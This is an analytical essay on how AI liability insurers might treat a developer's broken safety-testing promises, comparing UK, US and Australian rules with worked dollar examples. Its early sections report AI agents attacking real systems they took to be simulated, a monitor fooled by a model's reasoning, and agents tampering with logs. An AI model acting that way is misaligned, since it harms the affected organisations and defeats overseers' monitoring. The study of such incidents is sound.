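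An insurer would quote this frank admission, but Anthropic said that the omission contributed to the model's misalignment, not that it contributed to the incident. About the incident, it wrote only that more training of this kind would likely have made the model less prone to the behaviour involved. The omission was also a decision about training, and Anthropic does not name any change to its safety framework as a cause.

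The assessment has other gaps for an insurer. Anthropic found no single root cause for the models' biased reading of the evidence, and it had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It relied heavily on language models to classify what the models had written and could not check all of the classifications by hand. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The assessment also does not estimate how likely any one safeguard would have been to prevent an incident, which is the figure needed to apply a contribute-to-loss test.

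Anthropic's explanation also changed in six weeks. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. An insurer that settled a claim in August could have done so on the wrong explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason for caution in the other direction: researchers who have looked closely at alarming model behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

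### Running the missing safeguard afterwards

A developer can get some evidence of whether a safeguard would have prevented a harmful act by replaying the incident with the safeguard added. Anthropic did this with the records of the incidents, changing what the model saw at a chosen point and running it again from there. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope just before a harmful step, in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted against the real target in about 69% of unchanged replays, and in about 23% after Anthropic added a notice to the target system saying that access was not permitted.

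Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth:

| Safeguard | Result when Anthropic applied it to the records |
|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cyber requests | Would have blocked all three |
| A filter on risky actions by coding agents | Would have denied 66%, 55% and 7% of the model's actions |
| A monitor that reviews records afterwards | Would have flagged two incidents but probably missed the most serious one |

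The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer that had promised its insurer "to monitor its agents" could have kept that promise even if its monitor missed the worst incident. METR's June progress report (2026) similarly found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

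To study the effect of the omitted training, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5, continued its training with a broader set of the tasks that teach limits, and compared it with the released model in 12 simulated scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This is good evidence that such training helps. However, the experiment did not measure the effect of the smaller set that Anthropic had left out, and a score for biased reasoning cannot be converted into a probability of loss.

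Other figures in the assessment do not isolate the effect of one safeguard, because they compare models that differ in many ways. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. The relative risk is about 2.5, so an expert witness who used the formula would calculate a 60% probability that the difference between the two models was decisive. Anthropic also warned that its automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

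Replays would help less with Loss D, because a human attacker was in control. The developer could run the attacker's requests through the filters it would have added after a bad test and see which requests the filters blocked. But it could not find out whether the attacker would then have rephrased the requests, switched to another company's model or given up.

No published study appears to measure how much outside testing before release reduces real losses. Anthropic's experience suggests that the effect may be smaller than insurers hope. Its usual audits before the release of Mythos 5 did not reveal misalignment of this severity, because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated. A developer that had skipped those audits could fairly argue that they would not have prevented the incident.

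### Who holds the evidence, and what happens if it is missing

The developer holds most of the evidence, including the saved models, test results, logs and emails about the release, while the victim may not know that anything happened. According to Anthropic's first report on its incidents, the two affected organisations it had reached had not detected the activity. The developer can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and overlooked the fourth incident, which it found only in August while gathering records for METR.

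Outside investigators depend on the developer's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. But METR (2026) explained that the team had to return for fuller records after pointing out gaps in the first set, and OpenAI decided which days counted as part of the incident. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt (2026), so an insurer cannot assume that even an honest developer's records are reliable.

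Liability policies normally require the insured to cooperate, so an insurer can usually demand some of this material. In a lawsuit, a court can also order the developer to disclose it. But neither route helps if nobody saved the June version of Model M or recorded why the developer released it. Who pays the $80m then depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Question about Loss D | Who has to prove what | With the invented averages, but no evidence about this attack | With neither |
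|---|---|---|---|
| Could the lapse have raised the risk? (UK) | Developer: that it could not have | Insurer refuses | Insurer refuses |
| Did it materially raise the risk? (New York) | Insurer: that it did | Insurer probably refuses | Insurer probably pays, unless expert opinion persuades the jury |
| Did it contribute to this loss? (Nebraska) | Insurer: that it did | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

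The last column is closest to the present position, because nobody has real averages to put in place of the invented ones.

In the UK, a developer can show that a lapse was harmless only if it has good records. In Nebraska, as under a cyber exclusion, the same records could give the insurer the proof it lacks. A court can draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence, but it would find it much harder to penalise a developer for a log it never kept. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Unless developers are required to do this, a contribute-to-loss test favours those that know least about their own models.

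## What happens to injured third parties when the insurer may refuse to pay?

If the insurer refuses to pay Loss D, the hospital has to seek its $80m from the developer. The refusal does little more than delay payment if the developer is solvent, but the hospital loses most of the money if the developer is insolvent.

UK law lets an injured third party claim directly from an insolvent developer's insurer, but the insurer can usually refuse to pay because of the developer's breach. The main exceptions are in compulsory insurance, such as motor insurance.

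### Suing the insurer directly

Suppose the developer goes into liquidation owing $800m, including the hospital's $80m, and has $80m of assets apart from its insurance. Each creditor would get ten cents on the dollar, so the hospital would get $8m. If the insurer then paid $80m for Loss D into the common pool, the payout would rise to twenty cents on the dollar. The hospital would get $16m, and $72m of the insurance money would go to creditors the attack had not harmed.

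The *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010* (2010) prevents this by transferring the developer's rights against its insurer to the hospital. If the insurer must pay under the policy, the hospital gets the full $80m. The hospital can sue the insurer without first suing the developer, and have the court decide in one case whether the developer was liable and whether the policy covers that liability. Under the earlier 1930 Act, a claimant had to establish the insured's liability first, which could mean restoring a defunct company to the register just to sue it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010).

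The transfer takes place when the insured enters one of the UK procedures listed in the Act, including liquidation, administration and some arrangements with creditors. A US developer's bankruptcy in the US would therefore not by itself give the hospital any rights under the Act. The hospital would have to rely on US law, which also tends to let the insurer keep its policy defences.

The insurer can deduct money that the developer owes it under the policy. If $2m of the premium is unpaid, the hospital gets $78m. The policy limit still applies, so if the claims exceed it, the first claimants to establish their rights can use up the money. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Third Parties* (2001), the report behind the Act, kept this "first come, first served" rule because a scheme for sharing the money would be slow and complex.

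### Why the insurer keeps its defences

The hospital gets only the rights that the developer had. A judge said in a 1967 case, cited by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, that a claimant cannot "pick out the plums and leave the duff behind". If a breach of warranty had suspended cover on 10 August, the developer had no right to payment for Loss D, so no such right passes to the hospital. Scotbeef's claim for its spoiled meat failed in the Court of Appeal for this reason.

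The hospital must also meet the developer's burden of proof under section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* without the developer's test records and release emails.

Section 9 of the 2010 Act removes three obstacles for claimants:

- If the claimant does something that the policy required of the insured, such as notifying the insurer of a claim, it counts as if the insured had done it.
- If the insured company no longer exists, the insurer cannot insist on its duty to provide information and help.
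- Outside marine insurance, the insurer cannot insist that the insured pay the claimant first. In marine insurance, this protection covers only death and personal injury.

None of these helps with a missing safety test, because the hospital can write to the insurer in the developer's place but cannot run a test that had to be done before Model M's release.

The Commissions had asked whether insurers should lose more of their defences, perhaps where insurance was compulsory or the claimant had suffered personal injury. Few respondents supported this. Many thought insurers could escape liability too easily, but they wanted Parliament to change insurance law for everyone rather than give claimants better rights than the policyholder. Parliament softened the law on warranties in 2015, and claimants benefit too, but the change does not help the hospital if the attack took place while cover was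 suspended.

### *Archer*: notice a year late

Two judgments from 2025 show how a claimant can lose because the insured did not notify the insurer of the claim. Neither concerns safety practices, but an AI policy would probably also require notice.

Hannah Archer said a restaurant meal in July 2019 gave her a bacterial infection. For the hearing, the parties assumed that this was true and that surgeons then had to remove most of her large bowel. She emailed the restaurant in November 2019. Her solicitor asked the restaurant for its insurer's details in January 2020, and wrote again in May and October. The restaurant did not tell its insurance broker until 17 November 2020.

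The policy required notice "as soon as reasonably possible" and made compliance a condition precedent to the insurer's liability. The restaurant company went into liquidation in February 2023, so Archer claimed under the 2010 Act. She argued that she had cooperated with the insurer from that point, and that section 9 treated her actions as the restaurant's.

In *Hannah Archer v R ‘N’ F Catering Limited & Anor*, Judge Kelly (2025) rejected the argument. The restaurant itself would have been far too late if it had begun to cooperate in February 2023, so Archer was also too late when she took the same steps. The restaurant had already lost its cover, and section 9 could not restore it. The judge expressed "very considerable sympathy" for Archer but dismissed her claim against the insurer.

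Kelly also found that ignoring the letters had breached a duty to take all reasonable precautions to prevent or reduce loss. She judged this objectively, without asking whether the restaurant had seen the danger and ignored it, which is the test in the older cases on accident prevention. This finding was not needed for the result, but it suggests that a developer that fails to act on a claim should not count on a lenient reading of "reasonable precautions".

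### *Makin*: a condition without the label

In August 2017, a door supervisor held Daniel Makin in a headlock outside a bar near Oldham. Makin walked away but was found two days later to have had a stroke, which left him seriously disabled. His claim was worth more than £1m. Liquidators took over the security company, Protec, and the next day a court held it responsible for the assault. Makin then pursued Protec's insurer, QBE.

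Protec's policy required it to report within thirty days any incident that "may give rise to a claim". Its director learned within that time that the police wanted to interview his staff, but he did not tell the insurer, QBE, which first heard of the incident from Makin's solicitors in July 2020, almost three years later.

In *Daniel Makin v The Restaurant Muse Limited & Ors* (2025), QBE's policy provided that a breach "will entitle us to refuse to deal with the relevant claim". The policy called other terms conditions precedent, but not this one. Makin argued that QBE therefore had only a discretion to refuse, which it had to use rationally. Judge Pearce held that the words were clear enough without the label and gave QBE an absolute right to refuse. An AI developer cannot assume that its insurer must pay after a breach of a safety term just because the policy does not call that term a condition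 precedent.

QBE did not have to prove that the delay had harmed it, and it had little evidence of harm. Its claims controller accepted that he could not say whether any particular witness's memory had suffered. After QBE received the notice, its solicitors made only one enquiry, speaking to a police officer. Pearce acknowledged the irony that QBE's defence rested on the failings of the company that had injured Makin.

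Makin might have done better under a different policy. BTO's *‘Makin’ an insurer pay* compares his case with *Burnett*, a 2021 Supreme Court case about a man who died after door staff ejected him from a Scottish bar. His widow's complaint was similar to Makin's, but the insurer relied on a different term, an exclusion for deliberate acts. The court limited that exclusion to acts meant to cause injury, and the widow won.

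Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Importance Of Strict Compliance With Notification Provisions* (2026) criticises the unfairness of terms that let an insurer reject a claim over a trivial breach that did it no harm. It also presents the insurers' argument that early notice lets them find witnesses while memories are fresh. That is a good reason to require early notice, but a weaker one for refusing the whole claim when late notice has made no difference.

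### How silence could defeat Loss D

Suppose the developer's logs show on 12 August that someone has used Model M to attack a hospital. The policy requires notice within thirty days, but the developer doesn't tell the insurer. In December, the hospital's investigators trace the attack to Model M, and the hospital writes to the insurer the same day. On the reasoning in *Archer*, the hospital is three months too late and would lose the $80m even if the developer had run every test it promised.

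Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises claimants to ask for the insurer's details at once and to notify the insurer directly. This is good advice, but claimants cannot always follow it. Archer's solicitor asked the restaurant and got no answer. The 2010 Act gives claimants a right to information about the policy within 28 days, but only if they reasonably believe the insured is in one of the listed procedures. A developer that is still trading can therefore ignore the request until the deadline for notifying the insurer has passed.

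### How compulsory motor insurance protects victims

UK drivers must insure against injuring other people, and the law stops their insurers from using many policy defences against the victims. Section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 generally requires an insurer to pay a victim's judgment even if the insurer is entitled to cancel the policy or treat it as void.

*Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 148* (1988) also makes some policy restrictions ineffective against victims, including limits based on the driver's age or health, the vehicle's condition, and when or where someone drives it. If a driver promises to keep a car roadworthy and then hits a pedestrian at night with a broken headlight, the insurer cannot use the broken promise against the pedestrian. It also cannot rely on a condition about what the driver does after the accident, such as reporting it promptly. The victim only has to make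 sure the insurer hears of the lawsuit no later than seven days after it starts.

The insurer can then recover from the driver what it would not otherwise have owed. Under this pay-then-recover model, the victim receives the money before the insurer and the driver settle the consequences of the broken promise between themselves.

The protection has gaps. The insurer need not pay if the policy was validly cancelled before the accident, or if a court had already declared that the insurer could avoid it for misrepresentation. Compulsory cover is capped at £1.2m per accident for property damage, but not for death or injury to others. The list in section 148 also omits limits on the purpose of a journey, such as a ban on commercial use.

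### Employers' liability and nuclear accidents

UK employers must also insure against injuries to their staff. The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Regulations 1998 ban conditions that would free the insurer if the employer failed to take reasonable care of its staff, broke safety legislation or did not keep specified records. They also ban conditions that would free the insurer because of what the employer does after the accident. The policy may still require the employer to repay the insurer.

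These rules are a closer match for an AI safety promise than the motor rules are, because they concern how a business manages danger. But they do not stop an insurer from avoiding a policy if the employer misdescribed the risk. A promise to follow the company's own safety manual might also fall outside the ban, unless a court treated it as another way of requiring reasonable care.

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for US nuclear accidents, is a limited precedent for protecting victims when an operator breaches its insurance policy. It lets the regulator require plant operators and their insurers to waive certain defences to claims arising from an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They cannot argue that the operator was not at fault, that the claimant was partly to blame, or that the operator has governmental or charitable immunity. They also lose some defences based on time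 limits. These are mainly defences against the victim's claim against the operator. The waiver does not cover the insurer's defence that the operator breached a safety term in its policy, and the waiver provision gives the insurer no right to recover its payments from the operator. The regulator decided that even the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

| Type of insurance | Defences that fail against victims | Can the insurer recover from the insured? |
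|---|---|---|
| UK motor | Most rights to avoid or cancel the policy; listed restrictions, such as the vehicle's condition; conduct after the accident | Yes |
| UK employers' liability | Conditions about reasonable care, safety legislation, specified records and conduct after the accident | Yes, if the policy provides for it |
| US nuclear, after an extraordinary occurrence | Lack of fault, the claimant's conduct, immunity and some time limits | Not under the waiver provision |

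### Loss D under a pay-then-recover rule

If a similar rule applied to AI, the insurer would pay the hospital $80m and then claim it back from the developer. The table compares this with what happens if the insurer refuses to pay, using the earlier assumption that an insolvent developer pays ten cents on the dollar.

| Rule for Loss D | Developer is solvent | Developer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
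| Insurer may refuse | Developer bears $80m | Hospital recovers $8m and bears $72m |
| Insurer pays, then recovers | Developer bears $80m | Insurer recovers $8m and bears $72m |

The rule doesn't change a solvent developer's financial reason to keep its promise. It only moves the risk of the developer's insolvency from the hospital to the insurer. There is a good case for this, since the insurer chose to cover the developer, charged for the cover and could have asked for test results during the year. The insurer would also have more reason to check that the developer was keeping its promise, because refusing the claim would no longer protect the insurer.

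Section 151 of the Road Traffic Act deals with policies that the insurer can avoid or cancel, but a breach of warranty under the *Insurance Act 2015* suspends cover instead. An AI statute that copied section 151 alone might therefore leave an injured third party with nothing. The statute would also have to deal with exclusions, or an insurer could exclude harm from untested models.

Insurers would charge for the extra risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a loss like D where the insurer could have refused to pay and the developer turns out to be insolvent. The expected cost is $720,000 a year, or about 7% of the invented developer's $10m premium. That seems affordable, but nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. Motor insurers can spread such losses over millions of drivers, while an AI insurer might have only a few frontier developers as customers. Some insurers would probably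 decline the business, and the market already offers these companies too little cover.

A cap could make the risk easier to insure. An AI statute could follow the motor rules by protecting patients' injury claims in full and the hospital's own financial losses only up to a fixed sum. The insurer could still use its policy defences above that sum. Lawmakers would also have to make the insurance compulsory, because otherwise a developer could avoid the higher premium by going without cover, leaving its victims with no insurer to claim from.

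None of the prominent AI insurance proposals of 2025 and 2026 appears to contain a pay-then-recover rule, though a lesser-known bill may. Such a rule would fit naturally with Trout's suggestion that governments could require developers to carry catastrophe cover.

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already addresses this problem for self-driving vehicles. If an insured person makes software changes that the policy prohibits, or fails to install an update that they should know is critical to safety, the insurer still has to pay other people whom the vehicle injures. Those people do not have to wait while the insurer establishes whether the change or missing update caused the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows, but only if it proves that the accident was a direct result of the change or missing update.

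## Should a breach void cover, suspend it, or defeat only linked losses?

Suspending cover seems the best of the three options, provided the developer can still recover for losses the breach could not have affected. Voiding cover punishes harmless lapses and gives the developer a reason to hide them. Excluding only losses linked to the breach is fairer in principle, but if the insurer has to prove the link, a developer could drop many useful safeguards without losing any cover.

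The table applies each rule to the $175m of losses in the invented case, assuming the breach lasted from 1 April to 1 September.

| Rule | Losses the insurer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Void from the start | None | $0 |
| Discharge | A | $20m |
| Suspension alone | A, and B if a court traces it to something that happened before the breach | $20m or $30m |
| Suspension with section 11 of the UK Act | A, and also B and C if the developer shows that the breach could not have made them more likely | Up to $45m |
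| Contribute-to-loss test, if the insurer proves the link for D and E | A, B and C | $45m |
| Contribute-to-loss test, if the insurer cannot prove it | All five | $175m |
| Proportionate reduction | A, B and C in full, and 80% of D and E | $149m |

The last row depends on what the insurer would have charged a developer that did not use outside testers. Suppose that premium was $12.5m. The developer paid $10m, or 80% of it, so the insurer pays 80% of the losses that the missing tests could have affected. For D and E, that is $104m of the $130m.

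Discharge and suspension give the same result here only because nothing new went wrong after 1 September, when suspension would have restored the cover. Under Nebraska's version of the contribute-to-loss test, the insurer would pay $95m even if it proved both links, because the breach had ended before Loss E.

### The case for voiding

Voiding cover is the simplest rule to apply. The insurer only has to prove that the developer broke its promise, so nobody has to reconstruct an attack or estimate a probability. A judge could often decide whether the promise was broken from a model's release date and the testers' invoices.

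Voiding cover also carries the largest penalty, which matters if breaches are hard to discover. If an insurer would discover only one breach in four, the penalty has to be about four times as large to deter a developer as well as if every breach were discovered. But an insurer facing an $80m claim will examine the developer's records closely, so it is more likely to discover a breach that came before a large loss than most other breaches. This weakens the argument for a penalty far larger than the loss in question.

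The size of the penalty also affects the insurer's behaviour. In a year without claims, the insurer keeps its $10m premium whether or not it checks the developer's safety practices. In a year with $175m of losses, it saves $165m by finding a breach and voiding the policy, even if it has to refund the premium. Reed Smith's *Pressure points in cyber insurance policies revealed in litigation* (2023) describes "post-loss underwriting", in which cyber insurers check the customer's application for errors only after a claim arrives. Reed Smith represents policyholders, but an insurer that can void a policy clearly has a reason to do this. Inside Privacy's *Cyber insurer seeks to void data breach coverage* reports that Columbia Casualty wanted to rescind Cottage Health's whole policy, as well as deny cover for the leaked patient records.

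Voiding cover may therefore be easy to police and still lead insurers to police less. An insurer that suspects a breach in May could warn the developer, which would make an attack less likely. If it keeps quiet, it can use the breach to void the policy if an attack happens later that year. Some legal rules, such as Wisconsin's 60-day deadline, limit this tactic, but they generally apply only once the insurer knows about the breach, which gives it a reason not to ask.

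The developer has a similar reason to keep quiet. Suppose its compliance staff discover in July that a contractor skipped half of the promised tests. If the developer tells the insurer, it loses its cover for the rest of the year and may have to repay the $20m it received for Loss A. Running the missing tests would not restore the cover. The developer may say nothing and hope no large claim follows, even though the insurer's engineers might have helped it fix the problem.

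A larger penalty also stops working once the developer cannot pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if an AI system does enough harm to bankrupt its maker and exhaust the insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care about additional harm. The same applies to additional losses of cover. Suppose the developer has $80m of assets besides its insurance and no other creditors:

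- If the insurer refuses only D and E, the developer owes $130m and loses all $80m. The victims go without the remaining $50m.
- If the insurer voids the policy, the developer owes $175m and still loses $80m. The victims go without $95m.

Voiding the policy takes another $45m from the people the developer harmed and nothing more from the developer. A pay-then-recover rule would protect those people, but it could not make a bankrupt developer pay more. A very rich developer might barely notice losing a $200m policy. Voiding deters most when the developer could pay the $175m but would struggle to.

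### The case for suspension

A developer whose cover is suspended can restore it by repairing the breach. When the invented developer restores version 3 and tests Model M on 1 September, it regains 122 days of cover, for which it had already paid about $3.3m. Under voiding or discharge it would regain no cover, so it would have less reason to pay for the missing tests before the next policy began.

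Suspension also keeps the insurer close to the bargain it made. The insurer priced the policy for a developer that tests its models, so a developer that stops testing carries the risk itself until it starts again. A court needs to know when the breach began and ended, and when the loss began. Those dates can be hard to settle, as Losses B and E show, but they are easier to establish than what an attacker would have done if the developer had tested.

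Supporters of voiding could object that suspension lets a developer switch a safeguard off when it is inconvenient and back on before anyone looks. If nothing goes wrong in between, the developer loses only the premium for cover it did not have. That is true, but a solvent developer that does this is risking its own money. A summer without tests could cost the invented developer $130m. The objection is stronger for a developer close to insolvency, which is mostly risking other people's money, but voiding would not deter that developer much either.

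Suspension gives the developer little reason to report a lapse, though. It can run the missing tests and restore its cover without telling anyone. Reporting the dates of the breach mainly helps the insurer identify the claims it can refuse. The rule therefore encourages developers to fix lapses more than to report them, but at least reporting one does not end cover for the rest of the year.

Supporters of a causal rule could object that the date of a loss is a crude guide to whether the breach affected it. Suspension alone would let the insurer refuse the $15m copyright claim only because it arose in July. Section 11 of the UK Act largely meets this objection and increases the developer's recovery by up to $25m. But it also revives some of the disputes that suspension was meant to avoid, and a court can read the exception narrowly, as *MOK* showed.

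The objection is still partly valid for Loss D. The insurer can refuse the whole $80m if there was a small but real chance that outside tests would have stopped the attack on the hospital network.

### The case for refusing only linked losses

A causal rule matches the penalty to the harm the breach caused. Under such a rule, Great Lakes could not have refused to pay for a grounded yacht because of an out-of-date tag on its fire equipment. An insurer also gains nothing by searching the records for an unrelated lapse after a large claim, because finding one would not reduce what it owes.

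Under a causal clause, an insurer can still refuse a claim for a loss it believes the breach caused, as happened to the City of Hamilton when its cyber insurer blamed missing multi-factor authentication. City staff had an outside party review the refusal, and the review found that it was consistent with the policy, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025).

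Hamilton's case also suggests that the threat of losing cover can be a weak incentive. The insurer refused a claim for C$5m, according to the local broadcaster CHCH. The attack cost the city C$18.3m, so the city would have borne about C$13m even if the insurer had paid. If the risk of a C$13m bill did not persuade the city to finish installing the protection, the risk of losing another C$5m might not have either. The city may not have estimated either figure before the attack.

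A more serious problem for AI safety is how far a developer could weaken its safeguards and still be covered. As the relative-risk calculation showed, if a safeguard cuts the risk by less than half, no one can prove from averages alone that it would probably have prevented the loss. Many worthwhile safeguards may fall below that threshold, because developers usually rely on several layers of protection and do not expect any single one to stop most attacks.

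Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which cuts the risk of an attack by a third, and their effects multiply. Dropping one makes an attack 1.5 times as likely, and dropping all five makes it about 7.6 times as likely (1.5⁵). If an attack then happens and a court looks at each missing safeguard separately, there is only a one-in-three chance that restoring that safeguard alone would have prevented it. The insurer therefore loses the argument on each safeguard and pays the claim in full, even though dropping all five made the attack much more likely.

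The result changes if the court considers the lapses together. The chance that all five together made the difference is 6.6/7.6, or about 87%. Any two together make an attack 2.25 times as likely, so the chance that they made the difference is 56%, which is still more likely than not. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the policy contains five promises or one. Counting the safeguards a developer dropped together is easier to justify than the approach in *MOK*, which also counts the ones it kept.

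Under a causal test, insurers would pass on the cost of breaches that they could not prove had contributed to a loss. If an insurer cannot enforce a promise to test, it has to set every developer's premium as if that developer might stop testing. Developers that keep testing then pay higher premiums to help cover the losses of those that stop. According to Song, the Law Commission thought in 1980 that a causal test was unsuited to warranties because their purpose is to stop the risk from rising unexpectedly.

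### Paying a share of the loss

The rules so far make the insurer pay all of Loss D or none of it. A proportionate rule would let it pay part. UK law already uses one when a business carelessly misstates a fact before buying a policy and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth. The insurer can then reduce its payment on each claim in proportion to the premium it missed.

The reduction for a broken safety promise would work like a copayment, which is a share of each loss that the insured bears itself. The invented developer would bear $26m of Losses D and E. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that even small copayments can have an outsized effect on how carefully people behave. He was writing about copayments that apply to everyone, but one that applied only after a breach should affect the decision to keep testing more directly, if the developer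 knows about it in advance.

Whether $26m is enough depends on how much the tests reduce the risk. Under the earlier invented averages, the yearly chance of a serious attack is 4% with outside tests and 6% without. If such an attack costs $130m, as D and E did together, a developer that drops the tests for a year raises the expected loss by $2.6m, from $5.2m to $7.8m. The next table shows who bears the $7.8m under each rule, assuming that the developer is solvent and the insurer always discovers the breach.

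| What the insurer pays after such an attack | Developer's expected cost | Insurer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as under voiding or suspension | $7.8m | $0 |
| Everything, as under a contribute-to-loss test if it cannot prove the link | $0 | $7.8m |
| 80%, based on the missing premium | $1.6m | $6.2m |
| Two thirds, based on the chance that the tests would have made no difference | $2.6m | $5.2m |

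Suppose a year's tests cost the developer $2m and prevent $2.6m of expected losses, so they are worth running. The developer still saves money by dropping them if the insurer would pay claims in full, or pay 80% of them, despite the breach. Under the other two rules, it does better by keeping them.

The 80% rule doesn't fully compensate the insurer because the premium covers many risks. An extra $2.5m is only a quarter of the whole premium, but a much larger share of the part that covers attacks. The insurer could recover the rest by also paying only 80% of unrelated losses, such as the copyright claim, which is how the UK rule on misstatements works. But the developer would then again lose money on claims that the missing tests could not have affected.

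The two-thirds rule comes from a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Wright, which Song describes, for personal injury cases in which the victim cannot prove that a wrongdoer probably caused the injury. The court could compensate the victim for the lost chance of avoiding the injury instead of for the whole injury. In the insurance case, the missing tests would have had a one-in-three chance of preventing the loss, so the insurer would deduct a third. It would pay about $87m for D and E, and about $132m for the year.

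In general, if dropping a safeguard multiplies the risk by RR, the insurer pays 1/RR of each loss that the safeguard could have affected. Losses happen RR times as often but cost the insurer 1/RR as much, so its expected payout doesn't change. The developer bears the expected harm it has added. A developer also can't avoid the reduction by staying below a threshold of one half. If it drops a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth, the insurer pays a tenth less of each such loss.

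If the insurer instead refuses the whole loss, the developer bears three times the harm it has added. It might then spend $5m a year on tests that prevent only $2.6m of insured losses, which economists would normally call wasteful. But some extra deterrence may be welcome if the tests also reduce the chance of a disaster with losses far above the policy limit, because the insurer would not pay the excess and the developer could not.

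The main difficulty with the two-thirds rule is that nobody has real figures for its formula. The premium rule needs less evidence, but the insurer has to say afterwards what it would have charged, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. If a court accepted a premium of $20m instead of $12.5m, the insurer would pay $65m for D and E instead of $104m.

### Could insurers enforce these rules?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set premiums that reward AI safety. They base their argument on cyber insurance, where most premiums depend on a company's revenue and industry and hardly at all on its security. They expect AI insurers to do the same, because good data will be scarce and most insurers lack the expertise to assess an AI system.

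A safety condition can still work when premiums do not reward safety, because a developer that drops a safeguard may lose cover even if the safeguard never lowered its premium. But some of the evidence about premiums applies to conditions too. Cyber insurers have struggled to ensure that customers install required controls properly and keep them running. A company can truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication even though some of its old accounts do not have it.

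In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work. Even insurers' claims records may not show which safeguards were in place during an incident. Schwarcz and Wolff also fear that AI insurers would require symbolic safeguards that protect a company in court without making its systems much safer.

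If they are right, the premium-based rule works worst. An insurer that sets premiums by revenue and industry would have charged the invented developer the same $10m without the tests, so the reduction would be zero and the breach would cost the developer nothing. A contribute-to-loss test would also be hard to apply, because the insurer needs to know what the missing safeguard would have done. Voiding and suspension require much less information, but an insurer that does not know which safeguards matter may use either rule to refuse a claim because the developer dropped a safeguard that did nothing.

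Trout replied to them in January 2026. He accepts that insurers lose a useful tool when premiums don't reflect a customer's precautions, but argues that they can still require a safety standard before they sell a policy and check on the customer afterwards. His longer paper lists refusing claims as one of several ways to counter moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. In a footnote, however, he says he largely ignores how insurers handle claims because his interest is in preventing losses. His argument supports setting safety conditions and monitoring compliance, but it does not show how harsh the consequences of a breach should be.

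Some of his evidence suggests that monitoring can work without harsh refusals. He cites a study of US motorists who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. Drivers who volunteer are not typical, and an AI developer has more ways to hide what it does than a driver with a device in the car, but the study gives some reason to prefer frequent checks with modest consequences to rare checks with severe ones.

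Trout also reports, from conversations with people in the industry, that policies with limits above about $100m get a disproportionate amount of insurers' attention. Most cyber policies are much smaller, and a long questionnaire may be all the checking an insurer can afford for them. For a $200m policy, an insurer could pay an engineer to confirm each month that the promised tests had been done. Competition could still prevent this. Schwarcz and Wolff note that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their assessments light, and customers can move to a rival that asks for less.

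Trout therefore seems to have the better argument that an insurer could find out if a large developer had stopped testing, but Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument that nobody knows how much the tests reduce the risk. This favours suspension with an exception for unrelated losses, because a court applying that rule mainly has to know when the tests stopped and what they were for, not how much they reduced the risk.

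Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require audits, tests and reports of harm than rely on insurers. The records developers kept to meet those requirements could also help in insurance disputes by showing when a breach began.

### Australia's middle course

Section 54 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 combines several of these ideas, and courts have applied it for decades. It covers acts and omissions after the contract begins, so it would apply to a developer that stopped testing in mid-year. The text on AustLII, a free database of Australian law, sets out how it works:

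1. If the breach could not reasonably be regarded as capable of causing or contributing to an insured loss, the insurer has to pay. It can deduct an amount that fairly represents any harm the breach did to its own interests.
2. If the breach could reasonably be regarded as capable of causing or contributing to such a loss, the insurer may refuse the claim.
3. The insurer must still pay if the insured proves that the breach caused no part of the loss. If the insured proves this for only some of the loss, the insurer must pay for that part.
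4. The insurer cannot refuse because of an act that was necessary to protect someone's safety or preserve property, or that the insured could not reasonably have avoided.

The Australian test differs from Nebraska's mainly in who has to prove the link between breach and loss. If a breach is of a kind that could have contributed to a loss, the insured has to prove that it did not. New Zealand's 1977 statute also put the burden on the insured, but Song notes that it kept an all-or-nothing result. Under the Australian section, the insured can recover part of a loss.

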